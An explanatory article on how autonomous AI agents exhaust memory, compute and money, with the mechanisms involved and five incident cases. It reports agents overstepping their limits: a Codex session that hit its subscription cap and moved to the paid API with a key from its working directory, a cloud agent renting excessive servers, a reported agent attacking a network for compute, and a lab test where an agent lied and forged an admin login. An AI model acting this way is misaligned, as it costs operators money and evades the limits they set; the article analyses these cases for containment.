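# Resource exhaustion by autonomous AI agents: how a task consumes all available memory, compute or money, and how limits contain it

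## What does an agent use up, and what happens when it runs out?

Resource exhaustion occurs when a computer system runs out of a finite resource, such as memory, so that further requests for it fail or wait. Attackers have long caused it deliberately, but AI agents can also cause it during ordinary work. An agent repairing a program or analysing a data set uses memory, processor time and paid services that other work depends on, and it may keep using them after it has stopped making progress.

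An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or something else stops it. Each action outside the model, such as running a command or querying a database, is a tool call. Agents that run code usually do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a larger machine. The sandbox is often a container, which holds a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the machine.

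### One small task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a Python project. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

1. The agent program assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the developer's request, and sends it to the model, usually over the internet. The model's provider counts the text in tokens (units of a few characters each) and charges for them. The call also counts against the customer's quota, the number of calls or tokens that the provider allows in a given time.
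2. The model generates a reply, which costs more tokens. The reply is either a message to the developer or a request for a tool call, in this case to run the tests.
3. The agent program starts the test runner as a new process in the sandbox. The process takes up a slot in the operating system's table of processes, some memory, some processor time, and disk space for whatever it writes.
4. The agent program adds the output of the tests, perhaps several hundred lines of error messages, to the end of the prompt and sends the whole of it to the model again.
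5. The model asks to read a file, then to edit it, then to run the tests once more. The loop ends when the model replies without asking for a tool call.

The text that the model receives at each step is its context, which grows because it includes the text from all earlier steps. Suppose the opening prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each step adds 2,000. An agent that calls the model 20 times then sends 580,000 tokens in total, and one that calls it 40 times sends 1.96 million, more than three times as many. In general, *n* calls send *nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, where *c* is the length of the opening prompt and *d* is the number of tokens each step adds.

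Bolin acknowledges that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. With caching, the provider can reuse its earlier computation when the opening of a prompt has not changed, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models, the newest of them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 500 real software faults and found that input tokens made up most of the cost even with caching. On average, a task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code and 1,200 times as many as a chat about code.

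Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, but this doesn't limit the number of calls an agent can make. Bolin notes that an agent making hundreds of tool calls could exhaust the window. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length, and the run continues.

The tools an agent runs account for most of what it consumes on the machine. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on software tasks in containers without resource limits. At rest, the agent program held about 185 MB of memory. Running tests or installing packages raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for a second or two. In the most extreme run, on a medical imaging library, memory averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB. Before any work began, the container images already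 took up 2.9 to 17.3 GB of disk space each, and those for 111 tasks totalled 456 GB.

The same recordings show that each resource has to be measured separately. The number of conversation rounds correlated fairly closely with how long a task took (0.57 to 0.82) but hardly at all with its peak memory (below 0.11). An agent can fill a machine's memory in its third step, when it has spent almost no money, or make hundreds of expensive model calls that leave the machine idle.

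### When a fixed stock runs out

A machine has a fixed amount of memory, which all its programs share. Its processor capacity is also fixed but becomes available again each second, so a program's heavy use a minute ago leaves no less for other programs now. The operating system can slow an agent down and immediately give its processor time to another program. However, Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *TenonAgent* that slowing a program doesn't free the memory it already holds. In one run they traced, a coding agent's memory settled at roughly 150 MB after a burst of 469 MB, and stayed there while the agent waited for the model's next reply.

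A single waiting agent of that size hardly matters, but a host runs many at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandbox system of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports a peak of 1,048 containers on one production machine in a day, and stable operation with at least 3,200. A machine can hold this many because about nine sandboxes in ten use, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the processor capacity they request. The operator can therefore promise the sandboxes more capacity than the machine has, assuming that their peaks will not coincide. That assumption is riskier for memory. However, Zheng and colleagues calculate that if each of their agents reserved its peak memory, a 128 GB machine would have room for only 32 to 64 of them, and its processors would be mostly idle.

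When memory runs short, Linux, the operating system of most servers, first frees what it can, for instance by dropping copies of files that it can read again from disk. If the machine has swap space, an area of disk used as overflow, Linux also moves parts of programs' memory there. Disk is far slower than memory, so a machine that keeps moving data between the two may do little else. Everything on it then slows down, including programs that use very little memory.

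If this does not free enough memory, Linux checks whether it is out of memory and needs to kill a process, which is called an out-of-memory kill, as *Out Of Memory Management* (2003) explains. Linux chooses which process to kill mainly by how much memory each one uses, with adjustments up or down, according to the passage of the Linux manual reproduced in *oom killer*, a page about the mechanism. The process it kills may therefore not be the one whose request used up the last of the memory. For example, if an agent's memory is spread across a dozen modest processes, Linux may instead kill a large database on the same machine, even though the database has been running normally.

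If the agent does get killed, the loss depends on where its program runs. In Zheng and colleagues' set-up, it runs inside the container, so killing the container destroys the context built up so far. A task that restarts from scratch then uses all the same resources again. Zhang and colleagues keep the conversation outside the sandbox, so a new sandbox can continue from the last completed action, as long as no state it needs was only in the old sandbox's memory.

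A process can also starve, which means that it stays alive but cannot get the resources it needs because other processes hold them. A shortage of processor time usually causes delay, and the delay can also mislead an agent. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that is trying to make a program faster. It asks for ten processor cores to measure the program's speed, but gets only six for most of the measurement because other agents are busy. The measured time is wrong, and the agent, unable to detect the shortage, blames a fault in its own code. In the paper's experiments, scores on the same optimisation tasks rose in some cases and fell in others when agents shared an overcommitted machine.

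Process slots and disk space run out more abruptly. Once the process table is full, no new command can start, so an administrator may be unable to run the commands needed to find the cause. When a disk fills up, programs can no longer write to the databases and logs on it, though programs that only read may keep working normally.

### When the supply is metered

An agent that uses model calls and cloud servers uses up money, because the customer pays for each unit. The seller has far more than one customer normally needs, so the customer can nearly always buy more. The harm appears on the bill and not in the system's behaviour, since other programs don't slow down and no process fails.

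The same resource can be a stock or a metered supply, depending on the setup. Memory is a stock on a laptop, but it is metered in a cloud account that adds a server whenever the existing ones fill up. An agent that would crash the laptop in minutes can run for days in the cloud, because automatic expansion removes the crude limit that a crash provides.

Quotas lie between the two cases. A provider that sells tokens without any overall limit may still refuse calls above a certain rate, returning an error so that the request has to be tried again later. If a company's programs all draw on one quota, an agent that uses it up blocks the others. For example, a customer-service assistant stops answering because a coding agent elsewhere in the firm has attempted a test hundreds of times.

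The size of the bill depends on token prices, which are changing fast. In the runs of Bai and colleagues, the most expensive problem took, on average, about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. Li and colleagues compared list prices in October 2026 for models able to solve at least half of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line. The cheapest such model released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 cost 11 cents. Seven million tokens would cost about $31 at the first price and less than a dollar at the second. Server prices stayed roughly level, so with a cheap model, anyone who watched only the token count would miss most of the spending. Processors and memory made up 16.4 per cent of the total cost for an agent running on GPT-6 Sol, 33.5 per cent on GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2 per cent on GPT-6 Luna, all at their highest effort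 setting.

Bai and colleagues note that when use is metered, users do not learn the final cost until the task is finished, and that they pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### From shared mainframes to agents

Engineers met these harms as soon as unrelated programs began to share one computer. *Multiprogramming Stretch* (Codd, Lowry and colleagues, 1960) set out the conditions for running several programs at once on Stretch, an IBM supercomputer. One condition was that no program should cause error or "undue delay" in another, and the first example the paper gave of a cause was a program stuck in a loop. The remedy was a time limit. If it expired without a signal that the work was complete, the system sent an overdue notice to a console, presumably for a person to deal with.

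Two years later, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, described a machine at MIT that several people used at once from typewriters. They expected users to request overly large computations by accident, and wanted each user to have a special signal for stopping one. They also wanted the system to keep users informed of how much machine time they had used, so that users could judge whether a program was looping. The system was also meant to charge for computation time, memory and storage, so an accidental loop could run up a charge as well as slow down everyone else.

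Mainframe software later made the stop automatic. Broadcom's *Runaway Interval* describes a setting that ends any task that runs too long without returning control to the system. Broadcom notes that the setting doesn't detect a loop that repeats the same database operation forever, because the task returns control at every operation. An agent that keeps running the same test without making progress creates the same problem, because each command finishes properly and returns control. Zheng and colleagues counted up to 56 consecutive runs of one test command within a single task, though some repetition of this kind is a normal part of fixing a bug.

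Resource exhaustion is harder to predict with an agent because the agent chooses its own next action. The difference from older software is not absolute, since no general method can tell from a program's code whether it will ever finish. In practice, though, a programmer can read most loops, see what makes them end, and expect the same input to produce much the same run tomorrow. An agent's code is a short loop, and reading it reveals almost nothing about how much the agent will use. Its next action depends on the results of its tools and on what it has found so far, and, as *TokenCast* (2026) puts it, "no complete dependency graph exists before execution begins".

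Resource use can vary widely between runs of the same task. Zheng and colleagues gave one task to the same agent three times; it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions. Bai and colleagues found that token use differed by up to 30 times between runs of one task, though across their problems the most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Asking the model for an estimate helps only a little, because all the models underestimated their own use and their predictions correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that cutting a full specification down to a plain description raised token use by 29.7 per cent. A detailed brief therefore saves money, but the wording made no difference to how widely the runs varied.

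A task-hungry agent is one that keeps consuming resources for its assigned task, with no harmful aim and no adequate sense of when to stop. A runaway is a run that keeps consuming resources after it has stopped making useful progress. A run that consumes a lot is not a runaway if it is still making useful progress. A run can also exhaust a resource without being a runaway. The 4 GB memory peak in the medical-imaging task passed within seconds, but it could have triggered an out-of-memory kill on a small machine.

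Nobody can work out beforehand how much of a resource an agent will need, so operators must set a budget, an amount they assign in advance to a run, a user or a team. To enforce it, they need a governor, a mechanism outside the model that measures consumption and slows, pauses or stops the agent. Linux control groups can do this on a machine by tracking and limiting the memory and processor time of a set of processes, and a spending cap can do it for an account.

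## What has happened when agents ran without effective limits?

Some agents have run without a budget or a governor, and others have run with limits that failed. Five cases are publicly documented well enough to examine. Three led to unexpected bills, one reportedly brought down a company's system, and one began with a memory alert whose cause was outside the agent's task.

### Three unexpected bills

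The most fully documented case involves DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise the techniques behind the internet's main connections. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site that holds DN42's registry. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request, in which the poster said it was a friendly AI agent whose user had asked it to join DN42 and index the network. It asked an administrator to register it because its instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the shared stores where DN42 keeps its records. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire. DN42's members told it to read the registration guide and closed the request.

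To build such an index, a program sends probes to a network's addresses and notes which of them answer. Most machines on DN42 are small rented servers, so the job needs little capacity. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 gigabit-per-second (Gbps) connection, along with load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and some smaller services. The plan was to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". The agent then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. People discussing the case afterwards estimated that one server at $5 a month could have done the work.

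If the agent meant to try every address, extra bandwidth would not have let it finish the scan. Lan Tian's post discusses how long it would take to scan fd00::/8, a block of 2<sup>120</sup> internet addresses. A 20 Gbps connection carries at most about 30 million of the smallest possible probes per second, so the scan would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> years. A practical scan has to start from a list of addresses that are probably in use, and a small server is fast enough to scan such a list.

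After about a day, AWS charged the operator's card $6,531.30, an average of about $270 an hour. It later reduced the bill to $1,894. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed the problem only because of the charge, since AWS billing data can lag actual use by a day. The headings in Lan Tian's post place the shutdown, after 24 hours, before the bill, so the operator may have stopped the agent for another reason and learned the cost afterwards. In both accounts, no spending limit stopped the agent. It needed explicit permission to write code in a repository, which costs nothing, but its AWS key let it rent any server it chose.

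Other people may have caused part of the bill. Lan Tian's post has sections headed "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" and "Trying LLM Tarpits Against This Agent", which suggest that DN42's members tried to make the agent spend more. Egress traffic is data that leaves the cloud, for which AWS charges, and a tarpit is a trap that feeds a program endless worthless material. Judging by the order of the post, the agent had already chosen its servers before they tried this. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can rent far too much equipment for a small task without anyone pushing it to, but weaker evidence of how much that mistake costs.

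Lan Tian read the agent's messages directly and reproduces the chat logs with some editing. Only the agent and its operator could see the AWS account, so details of the servers and charges presumably came from them. InfoQ relies on Lan Tian's account and doesn't confirm it independently. One DN42 member suspected at the start that the request was a scam, because the wording did not "seem very agentic". According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". DN42 banned the agent and made a rule that only real people can take part.

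The second bill was nearly eight times as large and built up in under an hour. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, described the case in a report on AI risk. According to Help Net Security's summary, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got into a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls, which are requests to another program's interface. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted business transactions in progress.

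Churchill (2026) reports in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* that a global financial-services company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger, and had let it read and change the internal billing databases. The agent came to a record that contained a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data). Its tool for formatting records failed on this one, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Each attempt led to more paid calls.

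Those figures work out at more than four calls a second and roughly $3.30 a call. Both are surprisingly high for an agent that waits for each reply before choosing its next action. At $4.50 per million tokens, the late-2025 price in Li and colleagues' comparison, $3.30 would buy over 700,000 tokens. The agent may have sent very long contexts to an expensive model or started many calls in parallel. Some calls may also have gone to a costly service other than a model. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill says which of these happened, but the remedy depends on it. Shortening the context, for example, would make each model call cheaper but wouldn't reduce a per-request fee.

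The disruption to transactions has no clear explanation either. Churchill attributes it to the agent's permission to change the databases, which would mean that the agent altered live records or locked them while it worked. But thousands of rapid queries can slow a database for all its users, even if the queries only read data. If that happened here, removing the agent's write access would have protected the records but would not have prevented the disruption.

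Churchill's further claim that no amount of adversarial testing would have caught the fault, because no adversary was involved, is too strong. Software testers routinely feed programs missing and corrupted values to see how they fail, and such a test could have exposed this loop before the agent touched a real ledger. It would only have needed to count the agent's calls after the formatting tool failed.

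Mandiant investigates security incidents for its clients, so it can see records that outsiders cannot. But neither account names the company, and Churchill worked from the published material, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other. Neither explains who stopped the agent or how. The approximate cost and number of calls are credible as a security firm's findings, but outsiders can't check them.

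The third bill was much smaller, and the agent did meet a limit. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a large image and video analysis job that a developer had split across ten unsupervised Codex sessions. A ChatGPT subscription covers Codex up to a usage limit. When one session reached it, the session wrote scripts that sent requests directly to OpenAI's API, which charges for every token. The session took the API key they needed from a settings file in its working directory, where the developer's app kept it for its own use.

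On 19 July the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens. This cost about $453, or roughly 24 cents a request, a small fraction of what the accounting agent spent per call. The developer's card was automatically recharged three times, and the bill for July reached $812.47, although the developer had set a $600 limit for the organisation.

The subscription limit cut off the tokens it covered, but the session then switched to the paid API, where the limit failed. If the scripts were carrying out the analysis that the developer had asked for, the session was a task-hungry agent rather than a runaway, and it treated the limit as an obstacle. The developer says that no exploit or jailbreak was involved and that any coding agent can do the same with its default abilities. The account is first-hand, and its amounts come from OpenAI's billing export, which makes them the best-supported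 figures in the three cases. The export can't show why the session switched, so that explanation is the developer's reconstruction.

### A reported collapse in California

The most serious outcome on record is the reported collapse of a business-critical system at an unnamed company in California. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, an AI security firm that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, investigated the case in 2025 and described it to the Guardian in March 2026. The agent reportedly became "so hungry for computing power" that it attacked other parts of the network to take their resources, and the system collapsed. Those words are the journalist's summary, not a quotation from Lahav, and the case takes up a single sentence at the end of *Exploit every vulnerability*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of the story.

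The story does not specify the agent's task, model or permissions. It also omits how long the incident lasted, who noticed it and how the company restored the system. "Computing power" could mean ordinary processors, specialised AI chips or cloud servers.

The largest gap is what the agent did to the rest of the network, because "attacked" could describe at least three different events. The agent may have broken into machines it had no right to use, for instance through a software flaw. It may have used permissions it already had, perhaps to shut down other programs or give its own jobs priority on a shared group of machines. Or it may have started so many jobs that other programs ran short of computing capacity, which investigators later called an attack. In each case, the company would have seen much the same thing, a critical system that stopped working while an agent held the capacity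 it needed. But the remedies differ, since a break-in calls for better security between machines, a misused permission should be withdrawn, and a flood of jobs needs a limit on what one agent can start.

The rest of the newspaper story is consistent with the first reading but provides little evidence for it. It describes laboratory tests in which Irregular placed a team of agents in a copy of a typical company's computer system. In one test, a user asked for facts from a report that only administrators could open. The lead agent falsely claimed that the board was furious and ordered a sub-agent to use any exploit it could find. The sub-agent found a secret key in the database's source code, used it to forge an administrator's login, and retrieved the report.

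Agents can therefore break into systems without being asked. But those agents were trying to get a document, and the Irish Examiner doesn't report that they took processors or memory from other programs. The researchers had also told the lead agent to be a "strong manager" and to have its sub-agents work creatively around obstacles. The California agent's behaviour would be less surprising if it had similar instructions, and more worrying than the tests if it had no such encouragement.

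Lahav's remark deserves some weight because he investigated the incident himself. But his firm has a commercial interest in the subject, and he told the newspaper that AI is "a new form of insider risk". Without a written report or a second witness, the case shows only that an expert believes this has happened once, not how an agent seizes resources or how often that happens. The Codex session is the nearest case with a detailed record, but there the agent used a key from its own working directory, which is very different from attacking other machines.

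### A memory alert with an unexpected cause

Gradient Labs builds an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other companies. *Anatomy of an AI agent incident*, which the company's engineers published alongside a job advertisement about six months after the events, explains a chain of faults. The agent runs in containers on Cloud Run, a Google service that adds and removes containers as demand changes. Each conversation is a workflow in Temporal, which tracks long-running jobs so that they can resume after an interruption.

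Late one weekend evening, an alert went off because the containers were using unusually large amounts of memory. The engineers gave them more memory, which cleared the alert within minutes, and began to look for the cause. Memory use grew until a container crashed and restarted, then grew again. This suggested a memory leak, a fault in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. The engineers couldn't easily tell which change had started the growth, because every new release during the day had restarted the containers and cleared their memory. The number of conversations also fluctuated as several customers tried out the service.

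They first suspected the parts of the agent that handle many documents at once, but found nothing wrong there. They then used a profiler, which shows which parts of a program are holding memory, and traced the growth to Temporal's own functions, including those that fill its workflow cache. This cache stores workflow histories so that the agent does not have to fetch them over the network whenever a conversation resumes.

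Two experiments showed that the cache was using up the memory, not a leak. With five times as much memory, the containers' use rose and then levelled off, whereas a leak would have kept growing. When the cache was one-tenth of the size, memory use levelled off at a much lower point. The cache had a maximum size, but each container's memory limit was lower, so the containers crashed before the cache filled. The engineers fixed the problem by choosing a new cache size. A larger cache needs more memory, which costs money, and a smaller one means more fetching and slower replies.

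A while later the agent slowed down. On the first day, one of its language model suppliers had an outage, so the engineers moved work to other suppliers and the delay began to shrink. The next day the delay returned without an outage. This time it affected every part of the agent, whichever model that part used, and it rose and fell with the number of conversations. The models were answering normally, but steps in each conversation had to wait for a free container before they could start, sometimes more than ten times as long as before.

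The repair had caused this shortage. Cloud Run sets the number of containers based mainly on incoming web requests, events and processor use. Gradient Labs' agent receives no requests or events, because it fetches its work from Temporal, and it uses little processor time. The number of containers should have been low from the start, but Cloud Run also starts replacements when containers crash, and the frequent crashes had kept the number up. Once the crashes stopped, Cloud Run cut the number to very few. The engineers found and fixed this second fault in less than an hour by manually raising the minimum number of containers, and the agent returned to normal speed.

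No model chose to use the memory in this case, and the agent was neither task-hungry nor a runaway. The same settings could have crashed any program that uses Temporal. The memory limit contained the growth, since each container that reached it crashed and restarted, but the crashes then became part of how the system kept up with its work. The fault slowed replies and took up engineers' time, but Gradient Labs reports no lost conversations and no unusual bill. This is the only one of the five cases in which the system's operators explained the fault and confirmed the cause by experiment.

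The case also shows how easily someone could blame an agent for a shortage it did not create. When a system running an AI agent raises a memory alert and then crashes, the agent seems to be consuming too much. It took a profiler and two experiments to rule that out. For the California case, nobody has published measurements that would separate the agent's own consumption from faults in the software around it.

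### Why large bills dominate the record

| Case | Task and access | Resource used | How long | Who noticed | Damage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 scan, May 2026 | Index a hobbyist network; full access to an AWS account | Large cloud servers and network traffic | About a day | The operator, probably from the card charge | $6,531.30, later $1,894 | Detailed account by Lan Tian, who saw the messages but not the AWS account |
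| Accounting agent | Reconcile a ledger; read and write access to billing databases | More than 15,000 paid calls | Under an hour | Unknown | About $50,000; disrupted transactions | Mandiant case study, through Help Net Security and Churchill; company unnamed |
| Codex session, July | Analyse images and video; a paid API key in the working directory | 62.2 million tokens | One day | The developer, who checked the billing export | About $453 | First-hand post with billing figures |
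| California company, 2025 | Unknown | "Computing power" | Unknown | Unknown | Collapse of a critical system | One sentence in the Irish Examiner, based on Lahav's investigation |
| Gradient Labs | Answer customers; the agent's task was not the cause | Container memory, then the supply of containers | Unstated; the slowdown appeared on two successive days | An automatic alert, then engineers | Crashes and slower replies | First-hand account with experiments |

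The main loss was money in three of the five cases, but this does not mean that agents exhaust budgets more often than memory. Each case became public because somebody decided to write about it, and a large bill makes that more likely. A bill shows the amount, the date and who has to pay, whereas someone has to measure a slowdown against normal speed and trace it to an agent. Gradient Labs' engineers had a plausible explanation on the first day of their slowdown, because a supplier's outage coincided with it. They would have had no reason to look further if the delay had not returned the next day.

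If the DN42 agent had overloaded its operator's own computer instead of running up a cloud bill, the operator would probably have restarted the machine and forgotten about it. Another agent, which had asked to join DN42 about two months earlier, submitted a correct registration and then never connected. It received similarly little attention, with only a brief mention in Lan Tian's long post about the agent that cost its operator thousands of dollars.

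Selective publication can make large bills seem far more common than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 of 100 runaways cause only a slowdown and 5 cause a large bill. If the public hears about one in a hundred slowdowns and one in two large bills, the published cases will include, on average, about one slowdown and two or three large bills. Large bills then make up 72 per cent of the published cases but only 5 per cent of the real ones. The record will be distorted in the same direction whenever large bills are much more likely to be published than slowdowns.

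People's motives add to the distortion. A customer with a shocking bill has a reason to publicise it, since the provider may reduce it, as AWS did for the DN42 operator. A company whose own system failed has reasons to keep quiet. The two large businesses in the table are anonymous, and security firms made their cases public. Those firms sell protection against such failures and have little reason to publicise dull ones. Cases where a limit worked, such as a hard cap stopping an agent after $20, are even less likely to be reported.

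Some large AI bills don't involve an agent that failed to stop, so a count of large bills would overstate the number of runaway agents. InfoQ discusses the DN42 scan alongside the case of a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for one day. Attackers had stolen the agency's access keys and used them to run AI models. Tom's Hardware reported that Steinberger, the creator of the agent program OpenClaw, spent $1.3 million on OpenAI's models in a month. He did so deliberately, to see what software development with AI is like without a budget, and said that turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut the cost to about $300,000.

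For these reasons, nobody can work out from the published incidents how often agents exhaust resources, or whether bills cost companies more in total than slowdowns do. A complete set of runs would be better evidence because it includes the uneventful ones. The 144 coding runs that Zheng and colleagues recorded are a small example, though they come from a test set-up rather than a business. A company could collect the same evidence from its own systems by logging container restarts and waiting times as well as spending.

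## How does an ordinary task turn into unlimited consumption?

Published accounts of runaway agents report how much the agents consumed, but most explain little about how the consumption grew. Studies of agent software and users' bug reports give more detail. Five mechanisms recur in them: a loop with no stopping condition, retries after an error that the agent cannot fix, context that grows at every turn, agents that start further agents, and files or processes that nobody removes. Consumption grows at very different rates under these mechanisms, which affects how long people have to notice it.

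### A loop with no fixed end

An agent's basic loop runs until the model's output ends it, and nothing guarantees that this will happen. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for a path through an agent program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. Its first example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. The code runs each web search the model requests, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, stopping only when the model requests no more searches.

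Most frameworks for building agents let developers set a maximum number of turns, where a turn is one model call and the action that follows it. Hou and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't prevent endless loops if it covers the wrong part of the program. For example, one agent might write a report while another keeps sending it back for improvement. If the writer is limited to 20 turns per draft, it will stop working on each draft, but the two agents can still exchange drafts forever.

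The researchers scanned 6,549 public agent projects and confirmed 68 flaws of this kind in 47 of them (0.7 per cent). The scan finds places where a loop could continue without limit, so these figures don't measure how many agents have actually done so. It also can't detect an agent that keeps repeating the same steps even though its code looks sound.

If every turn costs about the same, consumption rises in proportion to time, and a slow loop can run for days without doing much harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment with agents that had their own email accounts and machines. A researcher told two of them to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days but used only about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 27 cents at $4.50 per million, less than the accounting agent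 spent on a single call.

Models also tend to keep working on tasks they cannot complete. Bai and colleagues compared 100 software faults that none of their eight models could fix with 230 that all of them fixed. The models generally used more tokens on the unfixed ones. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about two million for Kimi-K2. They suggest this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise an unsolvable task.

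### Retries that cannot succeed

Retrying makes sense when an error is temporary. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, an agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, which is two at 50 per cent and a hundred at 1 per cent. When the cause is permanent, as with the accounting agent's corrupted record, *p* is zero and every attempt fails. Consumption then depends on how quickly each attempt fails, because an agent can retry far more often if the error comes back immediately than if it takes a minute.

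Unlimited retries were the most common flaw that Hou and colleagues found, accounting for 17 of the 68. In a project called LiteRAG, the program requests a plan from a model. If it can't read the reply, it discards the error and repeats the same request, so a model that keeps making the same formatting mistake can keep the program running indefinitely.

Retries multiply when several layers of software retry independently. If an agent tries a tool four times, the tool tries its network request four times, and the network library sends each request four times, one permanent fault produces 64 requests.

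A user's report on OpenAI's developer forum, *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota* (2026), may describe a retry loop. Chronicle is a Codex feature that records the screen and saves summaries. On this user's machine it saved one summary a minute for more than nine hours, although the file names indicated that each should cover ten minutes. The logs show Chronicle starting two summaries of the same ten-minute period, two minutes apart. They also show repeated errors because the user had denied Chronicle permission to record the screen, a setting the software could not change. It isn't clear from the logs whether this error caused the repetition.

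### Context that grows with every turn

Because the agent program resends the whole context, turn *n* sends *s* + (*n* − 1)*k* tokens, where *s* is the length of the opening prompt and *k* is the number of tokens each turn adds. Adding up the turns gives

*ns* + *k*(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *ns* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *s* = 10,000 and *k* = 2,000, the agent sends 190,000 tokens over ten turns and 10.9 million over a hundred, 57 times as many. The two terms are equal at 11 turns, and after that the squared term is larger.

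Ordinary differences between runs therefore have a large effect on cost. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same task with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns. With the figures above, the 18-turn run would send 486,000 tokens and the 7-turn run 112,000.

Caching lowers the price of this repetition, because the provider charges the full price only for the newest tokens. The same paper gives prices for Anthropic's Sonnet model of $3 per million fresh input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. Leaving out the model's replies and any charge for storing text in the cache, the example would cost:

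| Turns | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.57 | $0.13 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $32.70 | $3.83 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | $125.40 | $13.64 |

Caching cuts the cost of the hundred-turn run by 88 per cent. But the customer still pays a tenth of the normal price for the cached text at every turn, so part of the cost still grows with the square of the number of turns. Even with caching, going from 100 turns to 200 makes the run 3.6 times as expensive.

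*Context Has a Price* (2026) explains that if the agent program changes something near the beginning of the context, the customer loses the caching discount on everything after it. In *Agent's own prior output is the #1 uncached cost driver at 35.2%*, a user of Google's developer forum counted 207 cache misses in a 2,422-step session.

The cost of most real runs grows more slowly than in the example. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) reconstructed the cost of 600 published coding runs, assuming almost perfect caching. Cost rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. One reason is that each turn added little text. Half of the tool results were shorter than about 300 tokens, and longer runs tended to have smaller results, which delays the point at which the squared term makes up most of the cost. The data set also left out every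 run that reached its turn limit, and those were the runs most likely to have been runaways.

### When compaction keeps a run alive

Codex and many other agent programs limit this growth by compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Suppose a program compacts the context from 200,000 tokens to 20,000 whenever it fills up. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the context fills again after 90 turns and averages about 110,000 tokens. Over a long run, the total number of tokens sent then rises in proportion to the number of turns instead of its square. However, the average turn sends 11 times as much text as the first, and a full context window no longer ends the run.

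Compaction can also cause a loop if the summary leaves out what the agent has just learned. A user's report, *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, describes an agent that read a set of files, compacted its context, and then read the same files again without ever editing them. Someone replied in the thread that a search for "compact" among Codex's open issues returned 993 results. That search counts any issue that mentions compaction, so it doesn't measure how many users had this problem.

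Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a rival product, describes a similar loop. An error message beginning "Autocompact is thrashing" appears when compaction has worked but a large file or tool output has refilled the context several times in a row. Claude Code then stops to avoid the cost of calls that make no progress.

Compaction may also fail to start. In *Silent Resource Exhaustion*, the blogger oolong-tea-2026 summarises a user's bug report about OpenClaw. When the size of the context window and the number of tokens to keep in reserve were both set to 200,000, the program calculated a negative threshold for compaction and never compacted. The context filled up until the model cut off text or returned errors, with no warning that the settings were the cause.

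### Agents that start other agents

An agent can hand parts of its work to other agents, called subagents. If each subagent can do the same, the number of agents multiplies at every level. When each agent starts five others, down to four levels below the first agent, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 agents. In general, if each agent starts *b* others over *d* levels, the total is (*b*<sup>*d*+1</sup> − 1)/(*b* − 1).

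If each agent works for two minutes before delegating, all 781 are running within eight minutes, which leaves very little time to react. The number of levels matters more than the number of subagents each agent starts. Removing one level reduces the total to 156, while allowing four subagents per agent instead of five reduces it only to 341.

Consumption also depends on what each subagent receives at the start. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user describes running Codex overnight in an old session with a long history. It started 360 subagents. A new session on his wife's machine started 352, but he calculated that his had consumed 2.6 times as much. He concluded that each of his subagents had begun with a copy of the parent's history.

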